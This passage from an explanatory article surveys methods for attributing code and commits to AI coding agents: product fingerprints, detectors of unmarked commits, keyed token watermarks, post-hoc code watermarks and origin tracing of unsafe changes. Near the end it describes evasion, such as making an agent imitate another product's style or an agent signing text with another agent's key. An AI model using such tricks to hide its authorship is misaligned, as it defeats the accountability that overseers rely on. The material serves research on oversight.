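*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a follow-up on the same pull requests, gives reasons to reconsider that result. Adding a marker such as a Co-authored-by line turns a one-line commit message into a multi-line one. With markers included, 55% of Copilot's commit messages and 84% of Devin's had several lines. Without them, only 2% and 28% did. The January study doesn't report removing markers, so its leading feature probably partly measured their presence.

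Codex writes unusually short messages, with a median of 35 characters, but the January study also took the feature's importance for Codex as a sign that its messages are detailed. An importance score shows that a feature helps tell products apart, but not which product has more of it.

The overall finding held after these corrections. When Ghaleb removed the markers and again trained the same kind of classifier on the 41 features, it still reached a weighted F1 of 95.4%.

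### Descriptions and code

AgenTag also compares the kinds of evidence in a pull request. Before the comparison, Ghaleb removed markers, links to vendor websites, standard templates and product names. The sample had up to 2,500 pull requests per product.

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| The 41 features | 0.847 |
| Added code | 0.589 |
| All of these together | 0.907 |

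The code helps somewhat in identifying the agent, since random guessing would score far lower than 0.589. But it adds nothing to the other evidence, and leaving it out gives a score of 0.909. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code and none did better, although three of them used only the first 4,000 characters of each change.

Other researchers have had more success with code alone. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a classifier that could tell five models apart with more than 95% accuracy. Code in an existing project may be harder to attribute because the agent has to follow the surrounding style.

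Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag, trained on four products, could recognise a fifth as unfamiliar. It averaged an *AUC* of 0.837. AUC is the chance that it ranks a random pull request from the new product as less familiar than one from a known product, so guessing gives 0.5. With ten labelled examples, AgenTag could add the new product to its list, but its average F1 over all five products was then only 0.674. Ghaleb recommends using it to decide which pull requests to check, not to settle who wrote them.

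These methods recognise a product, which combines a model and a harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that comparing agents with different models cannot show whether the model or the harness caused a difference in behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) tries to identify the model separately, from how it inspects evidence, orders its actions and recovers from failures during a task. That requires observing the agent at work, which Dana can no longer do. For code on its own, *AICD Bench* (2026) identifies families of related models instead of individual models, because there are now too many to tell apart individually.

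### Finding unmarked commits

Before asking which agent made a commit, Dana may need to know whether an agent made it at all. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent or Human?*, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They used accounts or markers to label commits from five products, then hid those clues and tested several detectors on repositories the detectors had not seen.

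The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, but at the threshold the researchers chose, its precision was 33.2%. Agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. In 10,000 such commits, about 590 would be an agent's. The detector would flag roughly 880, of which 290 would be an agent's and 590 a person's.

Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, while people's messages in the same repositories had 10. A detector that used only the number of words, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.792 for a detector with 32 features. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the 32-feature detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5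 expected by chance.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections. Commits are labelled "human" when they lack a recognised marker, and people often leave markers out. In AIDev, Ghaleb found that 334 of 6,618 "human" pull requests (5.0%) contained explicit evidence of an agent, such as a link to its session. This is a minimum, since an agent's pull request can also contain no such evidence. Researchers are therefore training and testing detectors on partly wrong labels.

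### Two products and two sessions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a fingerprint can help Dana. Suppose three sessions could have made a commit. Sessions A and B ran product P, and session C ran product Q. Dana has no reason to suspect any session more than the others. The commit has a long message, which P writes for 60% of its commits and Q for 10%.

Under Bayes' rule, Dana multiplies each session's starting probability by the chance that that session would write such a message. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

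| Session | Product | Before | Chance of a long message | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 33.3% | 60% | 46.2% |
| B | P | 33.3% | 60% | 46.2% |
| C | Q | 33.3% | 10% | 7.7% |

The odds that the product was P have risen from 2 to 1 to 12 to 1. The odds between A and B were even and still are, because both were equally likely to write the message:

odds of A against B = 1 × (0.6 / 0.6) = 1

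More clues of the same kind do not help. Suppose the commit also has a bulleted list, and this is ten times as common with P as with Q. If the two clues are independent, the odds for P rise to 120 to 1, and A and B are at 49.6% each. (They may well not be independent, since long messages are more likely to contain lists. Multiplying the two ratios would then overstate the case against P.)

To tell A from B, Dana needs a clue that is more likely with one session than with the other, such as the task she gave each. If she remembers asking only B for a function that retries failed requests, she can be fairly sure that B wrote lines 40 to 55. But this clue comes from her memory of the requests, not from the style of the code. It would also mislead her about line 12, since B's task did not involve the timeout.

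### A separate key for each agent

Another option is to make the sessions write differently on purpose. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, do this with a secret key for each agent. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, changes how a model picks its next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then picks one, with higher scores more likely to win. The method adds three steps before the pick:

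1. It shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
2. It raises some scores slightly and lowers others, following a pattern that also depends on the key.
3. It puts the vocabulary back in its original order.

Over a long passage, an agent picks more of the tokens that its own key favours than expected by chance, but a single token is not enough to identify the agent.

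An auditor needs the text and a registry that lists each agent's key and its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, but not the model, the prompts or any logs. For every token, the auditor calculates how strongly each key favoured it, averages these scores over stretches of 64 tokens, and looks for points where a different key starts to score highest. The method works only on code written after whoever runs the agents switched it on.

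Nian and colleagues tested the keyed method on conversations among four to six agents with the names removed. It credited between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, while language models working from the text alone managed less than 33%. All the agents ran the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the keys could separate agents that a product fingerprint would treat as one. With four agents, adding eight unused keys to the registry lowered accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.0%. A team with hundreds of sessions would need far more than 12 keys.

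The signal survived moderate editing:

| Edit | Change in token accuracy |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the text removed | −0.6% |
| Translation into French and back | −2.4% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | −5.3% |
| A tenth of the segments replaced with unmarked text | −5.6% |

These tests were easier than the main one because the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended. Also, nobody tried to remove or forge the signal, and the method is not designed to withstand such attempts.

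Nian and colleagues did not test the method on source code. Code leaves much less room for such a signal. In a sentence, a model can often choose between several good words, but after `timeout =` there may be only one sensible token. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing even one token can stop a program from compiling or alter what it does. A line as short as `timeout = 30` also has too few tokens to show a pattern.

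Copied text raises another problem. Suppose A writes a function with its key, and B later sends it back unchanged as part of a whole file. The function still consists of tokens that A's key favoured, so an auditor should credit it to A. That would be right if Dana wanted to know who first wrote the function, but it would not tell her that B was the last to write it. The 30 on line 12 would also carry no useful signal from B, because B only copied it.

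### Marks added after the code is written

A program can also add a watermark to finished code by choosing between equivalent ways of writing it. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) uses the style of variable names and eight pairs of patterns, such as `a < b` and `b > a`. Each choice stores part of a 24-bit identifier, and a secret key determines which part. The scheme spreads the identifier over many places so that a few edits do not destroy it.

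Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,750 Python files and recovered every identifier from files that nobody had changed. A formatter that alters only whitespace, like F's, would not affect the identifier. Twenty-four bits allow about 16.8 million identifiers. The researchers intended the identifiers for models, but a team could in principle give one to each session.

The mark needs a fairly long file, because even the shortest version of the scheme has to store 32 bits. It can also make code look odd. In the paper's illustration, `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`, and a reviewer could easily ask for the original form back. If B rewrites a marked file, the file will probably contain both agents' choices, with no boundary between them.

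Rewriting by another model is a more general weakness. Choi and colleagues describe complete regeneration as a barrier for every mark that depends on how finished code is written. Zhang and colleagues trained their watermark to survive rewriting, but detection afterward averaged an AUC of only 0.742. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives Self-Evolution* that survival depended mostly on which model did the rewriting, as some copied the marked part almost word for word and others dropped it.

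### Tracing copied code to its source

Agents also copy code from each other, so a fault Dana finds in one agent's program may have come from another agent. In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) use archived code and its timestamps to try to find the agent and version that introduced such a fault.

To measure accuracy, the researchers needed histories with known answers. They had groups of three to seven agents repeatedly revise a small request-routing program and let the agents adopt functions from one another. At a chosen point, the researchers inserted an unsafe change that let one kind of request skip its confirmation step. They recorded every later adoption but hid those records from the method. This produced 85 histories and 158 questions. In 135 of the questions, the fault came from another agent, and in the other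 23 it arose in the program under investigation.

The method works as follows:

1. It finds the first version of the faulty program that shows the unsafe behaviour.
2. It picks the three other agents with the most similar code. From each, it takes the most similar version and the first unsafe one.
3. It swaps each candidate's function into the faulty program and runs the result on 16 ordinary inputs, seven malformed ones and the request that exposed the fault.
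4. It keeps the candidates whose results are the same on all of them and chooses the earliest.
5. It repeats the search from that agent, in case the agent had copied the fault too.

The ordinary inputs matter because two agents can make the same mistake independently. Their programs will then share the fault but probably differ elsewhere.

| Method | Correct agent and version |
|---|---|
| Yu and Cui's method | 96.8% |
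| Comparing behaviour with every archived version, without step 5 | 77.2% |
| Choosing the earliest unsafe version | 42.4% |
| Choosing by similarity of the text | 20.9% |

When the comparison with every version failed, it usually identified an agent that had passed the fault on, not the one that introduced it. Suppose agent X introduces a fault, and Y copies it, changes some ordinary behaviour and passes the new version to Z. Z's program behaves like Y's later version but not like X's. The full method can still trace the fault to X because it goes back to Y's first unsafe version, which matches X's.

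Yu and Cui refined the method on these histories, which could have inflated its results, but it also correctly answered all 34 questions about new histories. It got nine of 11 questions right on two other kinds of fault. In both failures, an agent's harmless revision had made its program behave like an unrelated agent's program with the same fault.

An archive that lacks the true source is a more serious problem. When the researchers deleted every version belonging to the true source, the method attributed the fault to another agent in 128 of 135 cases. In the other seven, it reported that the fault had no outside source. It never indicated that versions were missing, so an investigator has to check separately that the archive is complete.

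Dana's Git history lacks version 1, so she could not use origin tracing to find out who put the 30 back.

### Imitation and new versions

An agent's habits are easy to change. A developer can tell it to write short, plain commit messages, for example in the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Ghaleb notes that this takes less effort than modifying the product. Someone could also make an agent imitate another product's layout so that the fingerprint points to the wrong product. Differences between agents often disappear without any intent to deceive. For example, a project that requires a standard template for pull requests removes many of them.

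Identification relies on markers more for some products than for others. In AgenTag, removing markers and names from the text lowered Claude Code's F1 from 0.717 to 0.446. Copilot's fell only from 0.985 to 0.971, partly because Copilot usually begins with a commit called "Initial plan". The vendor could change that in its next release.

Agents change over time, which can affect a detector's accuracy. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and did not update it. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits carried the text that its pull requests usually leave behind, which likely explains the lower AUC. Someone who used this detector to count Copilot's commits could have reported a fall and a recovery that never happened. People's commit messages have also grown longer since 2021,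 which makes them look more like an agent's.

Retraining can help, but it needs recent examples with reliable labels, which come mainly from bot accounts and markers. If agents stop leaving these traces, people will need fingerprints most, but the fingerprints will be harder to keep up to date.

A keyed signal is harder to imitate without the key, but an agent that can read another agent's key could sign text in that agent's name. A new model version can keep the same key, but the registry must list each version's tokenizer, or the auditor will split the text in the wrong places.

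### What Dana could infer about client.py

Suppose the sessions had no keys, and Dana has only the repository.

| Question | What she could infer |
|---|---|
| Did an agent write the new function? | A weak indication, mostly from the commit message |
| Which product wrote it? | Odds between known products, if the habits have not changed |
| Was it A or B? | Nothing from style if both ran the same product and model |
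| Where did the 30 come from? | The old commit that first set it |
| Who removed the 60? | Nothing, because the 60 left no trace in the repository |

Inference works better for questions about many changes than about one. A researcher comparing products over thousands of pull requests can tolerate some wrong labels, provided the errors do not favour one product. A maintainer can use a detector to decide which commits to ask about first. Neither has to treat a single result as proof, whereas Dana would have to in order to blame B.
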